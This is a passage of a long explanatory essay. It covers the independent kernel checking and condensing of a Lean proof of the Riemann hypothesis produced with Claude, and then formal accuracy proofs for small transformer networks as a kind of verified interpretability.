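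Compiling a Lean file makes Lean's kernel check every step of its proofs. Rubinstein at Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland at MIT had each compiled all 175,187 files by 21 November. Elliot Arledge published an independent rebuild, and Xataka counts dozens of people who compiled the code. Sutherland's team also rebuilt it on a machine without a network connection. The output, more than 61.5 billion bytes, was identical to the compiled proof that others were checking, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. This confirms that the compiled proof came from the published code.

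A Lean file can compile even if it assumes what it should prove, so Lean lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. These five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, which say that two statements that imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from anything nonempty, and that one can treat equivalent objects as the same object. The list would have included an extra axiom if the proof had an unfinished step, which Lean users mark with the word "sorry", or if it appealed to compiled code. In this respect the proof relies on less than Szeider's results from SAT certificates, which depend on Lean's compiler.

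**The statement.** Alpöge did not write the formal statement of the hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it. In words, it reads:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so the first exception covers −2, −4, −6 and so on. The second is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere. The zeta function has none at 1, so Mathlib assigns it one, and the exception ensures that this value makes no difference. Mathlib's definition of ζ is more technical than the sum that Riemann started from, but a reader who knows complex analysis doesn't have to trace it. Mathlib also proves that its function equals that sum whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and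 that it has a derivative everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties.

Comparator, a tool from the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly the intended statements. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Sutherland also tested whether the Lean theorem could be used to prove another statement known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This test would probably reveal a faulty definition.

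A Lean file can run programs while it compiles, so a hostile author might tamper with the check. The checkers therefore exported the proof as plain data and gave it to separately written kernels. In Rubinstein's run, a kernel called nanoda checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and found no errors. On Sutherland's machines, nanoda took 28 minutes and another kernel, con-leche, took just over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five of the 175,187 files because they exceeded a limit on the number of steps, and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

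Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another, which is the argument Hales made in 2008 for checking a proof in several systems. But all these kernels implement the same logic, and if that logic were faulty, they would all accept the same bad proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This makes a fault in the logic much less worrying, though readers now have to trust those proofs too.

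On 21 November the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative jointly declared their "full confidence" in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and certified that the statement and the proof were correct (quoted in Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Their certification covers only the classical hypothesis (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its*, 2026). For the generalised version, Rubinstein prints the five theorems and explains why they are stated correctly.

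Rubinstein ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model found the proof. This connection is a limited concern because the kernels' results don't depend on which program launches them, and he has published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the checks. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero".

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

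Within days, volunteers started a project called rh-trim to map the code and shrink it. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the code. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including several established mathematical theories that Mathlib lacked. They then used automatic tools to delete everything the final theorems never refer to. That removed at most about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

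On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a shorter version that he had made with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and a second edition, with explanatory notes and a guide for readers, has about 300,000. Sernau put the original at about 15 million lines, roughly 200 times the length of the compact edition. An ordinary computer with 12 processor cores can build the compact edition in one or two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine.

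Automatic trimming removed so little because nearly every line of the original served some purpose. The waste was in roundabout derivations of results the proof needed. Sernau briefly described how he removed it. He replaced definitions with their full contents until he had one long, flat proof, looked for steps to simplify, and repackaged the result. This exposed repetition that the division into 175,187 files had hidden. Some parts needed new arguments, including one that eliminated material connected to Vandiver's conjecture, a question in algebraic number theory. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while people suggested directions.

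None of this put the theorem at risk, because the five statements stayed the same and anyone could check each new version. Rubinstein finished on 26 November. Every file compiled, the axioms were again the three standard ones, and six kernels accepted the proof in a five-hour run of Comparator. His university's computers do not allow the protected environment that Comparator normally uses, but Sutherland ran it in that environment and got the same result.

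An outside developer who posts as jychang complained that Anthropic had finished a short proof before him. By his account, he had rebuilt about 70 per cent of the proof in 35,000 lines, using one of OpenAI's models on a $100 subscription. Nobody seems to have checked this, but if it is roughly right, people without Anthropic's resources could have produced a short proof. As with Konev and Lisitsa's certificate, we can infer very little from the length of a machine's first proof about how long a proof the theorem needs.

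### Attempts to explain it

The written version of the proof is 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which quotes Alpöge's guess that "most is unnecessary in the end". Many reports instead say more than 250,000 pages, a figure from Alpöge's own note, where he gave it as the reason for releasing only Lean code. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said on X that it had been a joke and apologised for the reaction. He had made Claude's text as long as he could for fun.

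Neither number measures the mathematics, but publications still cite the larger one. ITHome used it to estimate that the compact edition would come to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, and MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) repeated it in December.

Rubinstein posted the first serious guide, of 164 pages, on 21 November and a second version of 265 pages the next day. He wrote it with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The guide treats only the zeta function and aims at the style of classical number theory. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from (M) and proves the other two estimates from published theorems. It reduces (M) to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical terms, none of which it proves completely, and identifies which inputs come from the Lean code. Rubinstein also works through the simplest case of the construction,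 which starts from the lemniscate, a curve shaped like a figure eight.

By the end of November, two longer accounts had appeared, one of 1,687 pages from a project called rh-lean-roadmap and one of 1,155 pages by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. Both set out the argument step by step and link the steps to the Lean code. AI systems did much of the writing, and Root.cz reported that no one had yet given either account a complete independent review. Naskręcki keeps a public list of who has checked what.

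On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a six-page paper, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026). It starts from an average of a sum over *inert* primes, which are those that remain prime in a larger number system. If we allow i, the square root of −1, then 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), but 3 and 7 are inert. Holtz evaluates the average only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, and shows that these are enough to detect any zero with real part greater than 1/2. A sum over only some of the primes might miss a particular zero, so she uses a known result, a quadratic large sieve, to choose a version of the sum in which the zero still appears. She then states the remaining estimate in a simplified form, and says in the abstract that she does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs.

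| Text | Date in 2026 | Length | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code | 20 November | 17.4 million lines | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide, version 2 | 22 November | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses |
| Sernau's edition for readers | 25 November | about 300,000 lines | Nothing |
| Sernau's compact edition | 25 November | about 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| Naskręcki's account | by end of November | 1,155 pages | Awaits full review |
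| Holtz's note | 2 December | 6 pages | One arithmetic bound |

Rubinstein and Holtz both explain how a bound on a sum over primes leads to the Riemann hypothesis, and both seem to leave the proof of the bound to the Lean code. Number theorists have long known that a strong enough bound of this kind would imply the hypothesis, but they had no way to prove one. That proof is also the part people have found hardest to write out.

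### Unread and unreadable

As of early December, nobody had claimed to have read a complete proof from beginning to end. According to Sernau's notes, no mathematician had read his version through when he posted it. Alpöge wrote on 20 November that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and said no human understood it yet. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

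Gamburd's September essay, written before any of this, arranges proofs on a staircase by how much of each one a human has followed. He put OpenAI's 166-page proof on a high step, since nobody had read it, though somebody presumably could. He placed proofs that are "not merely unread but unreadable" above it, and predicted that AI systems would soon produce them because companies train these systems to satisfy a proof checker, which doesn't test for clarity.

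Alpöge's code seemed to confirm the prediction ten weeks later. No one could read its 17 million uncommented lines, which Claude had evidently written without regard for clarity. But Sernau's version then moved the theorem down a step in five days, so the unreadability of the first proof did not show whether every proof would be unreadable. Gamburd could still point out that Claude did the rewriting too, and that nobody has read the result. He also makes the broader claim that, apart from a few contested cases, mathematicians for three centuries certified nothing they did not understand. But much of this history is about those cases, and the people who relied on the classification of finite simple groups or on Heule's certificates did not treat them as marginal.

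He also describes a test proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak, in which a machine is given a deep conjecture, but no outside data or theory, and has to settle it. Sarnak expects the machine to fail, because people's proofs of such results depend on theories built up over generations. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not such a test, since Claude could draw on everything number theorists had published. If anything, it fits Sarnak's view, because more than nine-tenths of the original code went into tools, many of them from theories people had developed.

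Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft of a rival proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November. A specialist can read Masullo's argument and learn from it line by line, but nobody yet knows whether it is right.

The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize for Alpöge's proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

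### The four questions

Other people wrote Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge began, and anyone who has taken a first course in complex analysis can check that it is correct. Gonthier and the Flyspeck team had less protection against a misstated theorem, because they wrote their own statements. The formal statement of the Navier–Stokes theorem needs more care, because it has to specify what counts as a solution, how smooth the solution must be and which forces are allowed, and a small mistake in any of these could make the problem much easier.

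Outsiders have checked the steps of two very different versions of the Riemann proof, using more independent kernels than anyone used for the earlier cases. An extension of the proof shows why the list of axioms matters. On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had applied the method to the zeta functions of two large classes of number systems. An independent check the next day found that the code compiles but depends on three extra axioms, which stand for published theorems. Until someone confirms that the axioms match those theorems, the extension is less secure than the Riemann proof.

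No one person could take in the original code. The compact edition would fill about 1,500 pages at 50 lines to a page, which a determined specialist could in principle read. It is not much longer than Gonthier's 60,000-line proof of the four colour theorem. Rubinstein sets out the basic argument in 15 steps, which are easier to grasp than either version of the code.

People have begun to learn why the hypothesis is true. A reader can now see why a bound on primes that comes from divisibility would force the zeros onto the critical line, but has to trust Lean that the bound holds. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need new mathematics or an unsuspected connection between two areas. The link between primes and chains of theta lifts may turn out to be such a connection. Alpöge has said he intends to understand the argument and write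 it up properly.

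## Proofs about a small neural network

Once training ends, a neural network's weights are fixed numbers, so people can prove theorems about the network as they do about 7,825 or packings of balls. One useful kind of theorem is about how often the network gets the right answer. Jason Gross, one of the developers of Coq, helped verify the code that encrypts web traffic when he was a student, according to AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025). He then turned to neural networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues asked how long a proof about a network has to be, and whether knowing how the network works makes the proof shorter.

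### A theorem about accuracy

They trained 151 small networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each is a *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, cut down to 8,320 weights. A network's accuracy is the share of all possible inputs that it gets right. The theorem is that this accuracy is at least some number b.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain program never outputs more than the true accuracy of any network it is given. The second is the record of running that program on one particular network. A program that always outputs 0 meets the requirement but tells us nothing about the network. At the other extreme, a program can find the exact accuracy by running the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and counting the right answers. The exact accuracy averaged 99.92 per cent, and computing it takes about 141 trillion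 arithmetic operations. Like the proof about Pythagorean triples, with its million cubes, this proof covers every case but doesn't explain the result.

Running the network on every input soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. With 20 numbers instead of four, it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. A language model may have a vocabulary of 50,000 *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. There are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible inputs of ten tokens. A computer that tried a billion billion every second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years.

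### How the network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues examined one network closely and then confirmed that the others work the same way. In a step called *attention*, the network scores each of the four input numbers, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses these shares to average the numbers' contributions to the output. The output is a list of 64 totals, one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest total.

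The score rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by one. Shares are proportional to e raised to the power of the score, so each number gets about 3.4 times the share of the number one below it. If the input is 12, 41, 40, 7, then 41 gets about 77 per cent, 40 gets about 23 per cent, and the other two get almost nothing. Each number adds far more to its own total than to the others, so 41 ends up with the highest total. An input of 41 and three 40s is harder, but on these average figures 41 still gets 53 per cent.

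The copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this hardly matters, because only 2,401 of the nearly 17 million inputs contain no larger number. The order of the numbers also makes little difference. When the researchers deleted the part of the score that depends on position, average accuracy rose from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

### Shorter proofs

The first shorter proof relies on attention being an average. On the input 3, 50, 17, 20, for example, the researchers prove that the network answers 50 if it answers 50 on certain simpler inputs. In these inputs, 50 is still the largest number and 20 is still in last place, where the network produces its answer. They contain at most one other number, either 3 or 17. Roughly speaking, a mixture of 3s and 17s cannot push the network further from the right answer than the worse of the two would alone.

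In the worst case, the wrong numbers make up the whole average, and a proof that allowed for this would give a bound of 0. The researchers therefore had to work out what share the network can give each number and allow for little more than that.

There are at most 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose the three numbers, so the program has far fewer cases to check. It assumes the least favourable order and counts every input it can't settle as a mistake. This proof takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than running every input would take, and establishes an accuracy of 95.3 per cent on average.

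To shorten the proof further, the program must avoid checking every choice of three numbers. One way is to treat all the numbers well below the largest as interchangeable and assume the worst case among them. Another is to replace the 64-by-64 table of attention scores with a single scale on which each number has a fixed place, and bound the error this causes.

Each shortcut uses the worst case for some quantity, and these worst cases may be unable to occur together. Suppose that one part of the network contributes y to a total and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0. But if we find the minimum of each part separately, we get 0 and −10, so we can conclude only that the sum is at least −10. We can avoid this by moving the shared part from one term to the other before finding the minimums. This change alone raised one bound from 34.9 to 70.2 per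 cent.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy proved | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (runs every input) | 141 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Attention is an average, and order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Much smaller numbers are interchangeable | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Attention scores follow a single scale | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
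| The same, without multiplying out the matrices behind the scores | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks, and Gross and colleagues rounded the other figures to powers of 2. They tried 102 strategies, 100 of them variants of the shorter proofs.

The strategies also work on longer inputs. The team trained another 604 networks, and the proof based on three numbers gave average bounds of 94.1 per cent for five numbers, 91.4 per cent for ten and 88.4 per cent for twenty, in under two minutes. With 50,000 tokens there would be about 10¹⁴ choices of three, which may still be feasible to check. However, the method depends on the task being this simple, and a language model has to do more than find the largest token and copy it to continue a sentence.

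The proofs divide the inputs into groups and bound the accuracy on each, so the bounds can be recombined for any other mixture of the same inputs. Testing a few thousand random inputs would also give a good estimate of the accuracy, and the researchers used sampling for longer inputs. But a sample gives little information about inputs that are rare in it and common in use.

### Does a short proof show understanding?

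The last column of the table gives the team's measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers that the proof uses without explaining why they have those values. Running every input produces 64 totals for each of 16.8 million inputs, or 1.1 billion unexplained numbers. The shorter proofs leave far fewer, and the researchers conclude that short proofs seem both to require understanding and to provide it.

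This connection is partly built in, because the length of a proof and the amount it leaves unexplained both depend on how many cases the program goes through. Comparing networks gives better evidence. The attention scores lie closer to a single scale in some networks than in others, so the explanation is more accurate for those networks. Among proofs of the same length, more accurate explanations go with better bounds. For one group of strategies, this accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation between networks.

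As the table shows, using more of the explanation generally makes the bound worse. Gross and colleagues compare this to compressing a file, where a smaller file usually loses more detail. They also found a part of the network that they couldn't compress. They know that it copies numbers but not how its weights do this, so every proof has to work out a 64 × 64 table of 4,096 entries. Those entries are roughly what remains unexplained in the shortest proofs.

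A short proof can also omit what a person would mention first. The proofs based on a single scale never use the fact that larger numbers come higher on it, because the program calculates each number's place. The researchers note that there would therefore be no reason for an automatic search for short proofs to report it. They add that their proofs did not lead to any really new insight into the networks.

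### Small errors that add up

The researchers name "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices of weights. Most of the table follows the single scale, but each matrix also contains a remainder that looks like noise, and a proof has to bound the error these remainders could cause together.

In the network they studied most closely, the combined remainder changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. One step up in the size of a number is worth about 7 on the same scale, so the remainder cannot change which number scores highest. But to find the figure 1.85, a program has to multiply out the matrices, which is the work that a short proof tries to avoid. The cheaper methods give these limits:

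- 5.67, if the program removes the main patterns first and multiplies out only some of the matrices
- about 43, if it multiplies together the most that each matrix can stretch anything
- about 97, if its work may grow only in proportion to the number of weights
- 2,732, by the crudest method

With a limit of 43, the network might still score a number higher than one six steps larger. A limit of 2,732 doesn't rule out any such mistake, because the scores for the numbers 0 to 63 span only about 440.

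The limits are so high because the program must assume that each matrix magnifies the previous error as much as it can. In reality the errors mostly cancel. If we add up a hundred errors of +1 or −1 with random signs, the total is typically about 10 in size, but someone who knows nothing about the signs can guarantee only that it is no more than 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with arguments about the typical case, which would no longer be proofs in the usual sense.

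### Adding on a circle

The networks that find the largest number consist of little more than attention. Most transformers also have layers of *neurons*, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a short proof about such a layer. Their networks add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59, so the answer to 40 + 30 is 11.

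Other researchers had found that these networks place the 59 numbers around a circle. If two inputs have angles A and B, the network averages their positions, and the average points in the direction s = (A + B)/2. The neurons then have to double this angle, because the correct answer lies at A + B. Earlier researchers had tried all 3,481 pairs of inputs and confirmed that the neurons do this, but could not say how.

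Yip and colleagues found that the 512 neurons approximate an integral. Write t for the angle of a possible answer. Then

∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t),

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when t = 2s, which is the correct answer. A student can estimate an integral by drawing rectangles under the curve and adding up their areas. In the network, each neuron supplies one rectangle, with its place and width set by the weights.

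This explanation leads to a proof that doesn't need to try any inputs. Most of the proof concerns the half of each neuron's output that isn't linear. The slope of that curve is never more than 2, so at a distance x from a neuron's own angle, the curve differs from the height of the rectangle by at most 2x. Adding up these maximum errors over all the neurons gives a limit on the total error that holds for every pair of inputs. The most closely studied network uses four circles. The limits for these circles are between 48 and 70 per cent of the average size of the integral, while the actual errors are between 3 and 5 per cent.

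The gap has the same cause as before. Some rectangles overlap and others leave spaces between them, and the errors partly cancel, but the researchers don't know an efficient way to calculate by how much. Their proof covers only the layer of neurons and doesn't bound the accuracy of the whole network. Of the 151 networks they trained, 100 matched their description closely enough for the team to calculate limits.

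They also explained why the networks answer correctly when two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle. The average of two such inputs is near the centre and hardly points in any direction, so the method should fail. But most neurons also respond weakly to a second circle, on which every angle is doubled, and in exactly these cases the second response favours the right answer. The earlier explanation had left out this second response.

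### Multiplying permutations

Proofs can also help decide between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that take two rearrangements of five objects and have to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways.

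Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network and an explanation of it, and works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that does exactly what the explanation describes.
2. For each pair, find the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
3. Find a limit on how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is greater than the limit.

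The program counts only pairs that the real network gets right. A false explanation can only lower the count, so the program doesn't rely on the explanation being true. Like a certificate, an explanation can therefore come from any source, including an AI system whose workings nobody understands.

The researchers tested one earlier team's explanation, that each neuron responds in the same way to whole families of rearrangements, and the program gave a bound of 0 for all 100 networks. The researchers' own explanation groups the neurons by small sets of points that the rearrangements shuffle among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. It implies that the idealised network treats every pair alike, so the program has to run that network only once. The bound was then at least 95 per cent for 45 of the 100 networks, and the program took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2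 seconds for trying every pair.

For about half of the networks, the new explanation also gave a bound of 0. The researchers found that many of these networks did work differently. Some, for example, lacked neurons for some of the pairs of points that the explanation requires. Among the 55 networks without such differences, the average bound was 91.7 per cent.

The failed proofs therefore showed the researchers where their explanation was wrong, which the usual experiments might have missed. The earlier team had tested its explanation by altering parts of the network and watching the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results again seemed to support it.

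A bound of 0 is still weak evidence against an explanation. The families that the earlier team described do exist, and the bound may have come out as 0 because the program assumed more harm than necessary. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on judging explanations of neural networks, recommends this kind of proof because it rewards explanations for being both accurate and simple.

### Larger networks and AI-written accounts

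People wrote all of these proofs by hand, for one kind of network at a time. In his 2024 talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross asked what people would need to trust an automatic system that explained networks. He answered that they would need formal proof, and he named unstructured noise as the remaining bottleneck.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to produce such proofs automatically. A *crosscoder* is a second network that researchers train to describe the activity in every layer of the first as a combination of a few *features*, which ideally correspond to ideas people can name. The paper gives a fixed procedure for turning any crosscoder into a proof about the original network. At each layer, the error obeys the rule

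error after this layer ≤ K × error before it + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Suppose that K is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01. After ten layers the limit is about 10, a thousand times the error from a single layer.

The team tried this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with about 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. They got useful bounds for single layers of neurons, but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features act on the same neuron at once. On average, the strongest feature accounted for about 30 per cent of the total effect on a neuron. When the team trained crosscoders with a penalty for this overlap, the figure rose to 60 per cent, and the crosscoders described the original network almost as accurately. Researchers may therefore be able to train descriptions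 that are easier to prove things about, although this has not yet produced a bound for a whole language model.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the 2024 work on finding the largest number, has released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC offers them as test cases for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. According to 4o4-ai's summary of the release, also titled *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They expect that networks with a few hundred weights will have to become easy to understand before anyone can fully understand a language model with billions.

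This is consistent with a 95 per cent bound for a network of 8,320 weights, because a proof of high accuracy can leave a lot unexplained. ARC means a more demanding kind of understanding.

AI systems have begun to contribute to this work, but mostly to its general theory. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), researchers asked OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to try several proof strategies, and it derived theorems about what attention can compute, working in ordinary mathematical language. The researchers then asked it for Lean versions and edited the code to make it readable and reusable. The theorems concern a type of network and do not explain any particular trained one. The researchers hope their code will help AI agents explain trained networks next.

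Researchers also use Lean in work on trained networks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes with Lean code and experiments on models with public weights.

AI systems could soon remove the need to write each proof by hand, given how quickly they formalised the sphere-packing proofs. They may not be able to stop errors from adding up, though. If there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel, AI systems will not find one, and only a longer proof will solve the problem.

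### The four questions

The statement is easy to check when the task has an exact definition, as finding the largest number does. Writing a good story has no such definition, so a theorem about a story-writing model can only cover how well the model predicts a given set of texts. Even for finding the largest number, there is a small mismatch, because the general arguments treat the weights as exact real numbers, while a computer rounds at every step. Gross and colleagues think existing methods could close this gap, but they leave that for later.

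People checked the general arguments in the proofs about the largest number, and ordinary programs did the calculations. No proof assistant checked either. The researchers published their code but didn't write out any calculation in full as a formal proof. The theorems are therefore about as secure as Appel and Haken's theorem was in 1976, though anyone can repeat the shorter calculations in minutes.

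Whether one person can survey the whole proof depends on how loose a bound on the network's accuracy they will accept. Someone who checked one operation a second without stopping would need about 4.5 million years for the proof that runs every input, 13 months for the 95.3 per cent bound and 24 days for the 70.2 per cent bound. The last proof is nearly surveyable, but its bound is far below the network's actual accuracy.

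People do learn why the network succeeds, because the shorter proofs depend on the explanation that it gives the largest number the greatest share of its attention and copies it. But they don't learn why the noise in the weights does so little harm. The network is right 99.92 per cent of the time, and much of the gap between that figure and the shorter proofs' bounds comes from allowing for harm that the noise never causes.

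## Where an account of a network resembles a proof and where it does not

The table compares six cases on the four questions. The last row is the small network that finds the largest of four numbers, and "size" in that row means the amount of computation the proof takes.

| Case | Size at first | Size now | Is the statement the one intended? | What checked the steps? | Can one person take in the whole? | Does anyone learn why? |
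|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | 1,482 configurations | 633 configurations, or 60,000 lines of Coq | Yes, and it is easy to read | Coq | The plan, but not the cases | In part |
| Kepler conjecture | 300 pages and at least 40,000 lines of code | About 500,000 lines of proof scripts | Yes, in about a page | HOL Light and Isabelle | The text, but not the calculations | In part |
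| Pythagorean triples | 200 terabytes | 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can regenerate the rest | Yes, and a schoolchild can follow it | Certificate checkers and Coq | The plan, but not the certificate | Hardly |
| Discrepancy greater than 2 | 13 gigabytes | 850 megabytes | Yes | A certificate checker | The plan, but not the certificate | From Tao's proof, except for the limit of 1,160 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17.4 million lines | 76,000 lines | Yes, and other people wrote it first | Six kernels | Nobody yet | In part |
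| Largest of four numbers | 141 trillion operations, for 99.9% accuracy | 34 million operations, for 95.3% | Yes, because the task is exact | Ordinary programs | Only if the bound is loose | In part, but not why the noise is harmless |

Checking has changed the most since 1976. Appel and Haken's referees had one independent program to compare with the original, and the referees of the Kepler conjecture's proof gave up. In November 2026 Rubinstein ran six kernels on the compact proof of the Riemann hypothesis in five hours. Yu and Jia doubt that more checkers can settle the matter, because every kernel depends on a compiler, an operating system and a chip. A bug in Coq's kernel briefly let it certify false theorems in the early 2010s, and the Pentium processor of 1994 got some divisions wrong. Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix, showed that a doctored compiler can corrupt a program whose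 code is faultless. These are fair examples, but a single fault would have had to mislead all six kernels in the same way.

People now put most of their effort into the statement and the places where checked parts meet. In both Flyspeck and Szeider's rerun of the hexagon problem, the weakness lay outside the parts a kernel had checked. Flyspeck's weakest point was a translation done by hand, and Szeider's rerun failed because of how his tool named the certificates.

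Some proofs also became far shorter. In 2025 Yu and Jia expected machine-made proofs to be hard to shorten, because deleting any small step might break the verification. Deletion barely shortened the Riemann proof, as they expected, but Sernau's rewriting made it more than 200 times shorter. Yu and Jia also point to results in logic showing that, within a given system, some theorems can't be proved much more briefly. The theorem about Pythagorean triples may be one of these, since nobody has found a short replacement for its certificate in ten years.

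### The comparison in print

Mathematicians rely on theorems whose proofs nobody has read, because people can read the statement and machines can check the proof. By analogy, the argument goes, people could rely on a complete account of a neural network even if it were too long or too strange to read.

Few writers have directly compared accounts of networks with proofs. Gross and his colleagues come closest to endorsing the analogy, since they measure how well an account explains a network by the length of the proof it makes possible. In slides from a 2024 talk about this work at the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute in California, a claim about the network's behaviour corresponds to the theorem, a computation that never understates the worst-case error corresponds to the proof, and the amount of computing it takes corresponds to the proof's length. The slides also include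 the question of whether, if AI systems as capable as people arrived tomorrow, we could build an automated way of finding explanations that deserved our trust.

In *Explanation* (2023), Gilles Dowek, a logician at the French research institute Inria, makes the comparison to show that both sides can lack an explanation. He starts from a bank that lets a computer decide on loans and owes each applicant a reason. He asks whether a proof could serve as the reason, and finds four proofs that explain nothing. They are the proof of the four colour theorem, a computed weather forecast, the multiplication of two arbitrary numbers, and the calculation by which a program labels a picture "dog" because it is closer, on average, to stored pictures of dogs than to stored pictures of cats.

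Dowek illustrates what is missing with another multiplication, 12,345,679 × 36 = 444,444,444. Long multiplication proves this but makes the row of 4s look like a coincidence. A better proof starts from 12,345,679 × 9 = 111,111,111. Multiplying both sides by any digit n gives a row of nine n's, and 36 is 9 × 4. He defines an explanation as a proof of this kind, which establishes a general statement with one argument that covers all cases and then applies it to the case in question.

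By that definition, the four colour theorem is only partly explained. It has a general statement, that all 1,482 configurations are reducible, but the only known proof checks them one at a time. The program that labels pictures lacks even a general statement, so "we do not even see what there is to explain".

Dowek allows that researchers may find general statements about such programs, and they have found some for small networks. In the network that finds the largest number, for example, each number gets about 3.4 times the attention of the number one below it. This statement covers all the network's inputs and does much to explain its answers, but it is only approximately true. Nobody has a comparable set of statements for a whole language model.

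### What would the theorem be?

Anyone who has studied complex analysis can read the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, but "this model is safe" has no agreed formal version. Whether an answer does harm depends on who asked for it and what they do next, and neither is in the weights.

The best reply is to replace "safe" with narrower claims that can be stated exactly. A bank could ask for a proof that its model never changes a decision when only the applicant's gender changes. Dowek notes that a rule rejecting applicants for their eye colour would be a perfectly good and completely transparent explanation of a rejection. People need the explanation to object to the rule, but they also have to decide for themselves which rules are acceptable.

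For any network, it also makes sense to claim that the account's outputs differ from the network's by no more than a stated amount on a stated set of inputs. Proving this would establish that the account is faithful, but someone would still have to find out from the account whether the network does anything dangerous. A person can look through a readable account for unwelcome surprises. With an unreadable one, people can only ask exactly stated questions that a program can answer, so the account helps with safety only as far as they can specify the dangers they are worried about.

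### Approximate accounts and partial checks

A proof is either correct or not, while an account of a network may be roughly right. Researchers often describe a simplified network and then collect evidence that the real one resembles it. Dowek's example of a weather forecast is similar. The computation proves that it will be 19°C in Tokyo tomorrow in an imaginary world that obeys the model's equations, but only comparison with real temperatures can show that that world resembles ours.

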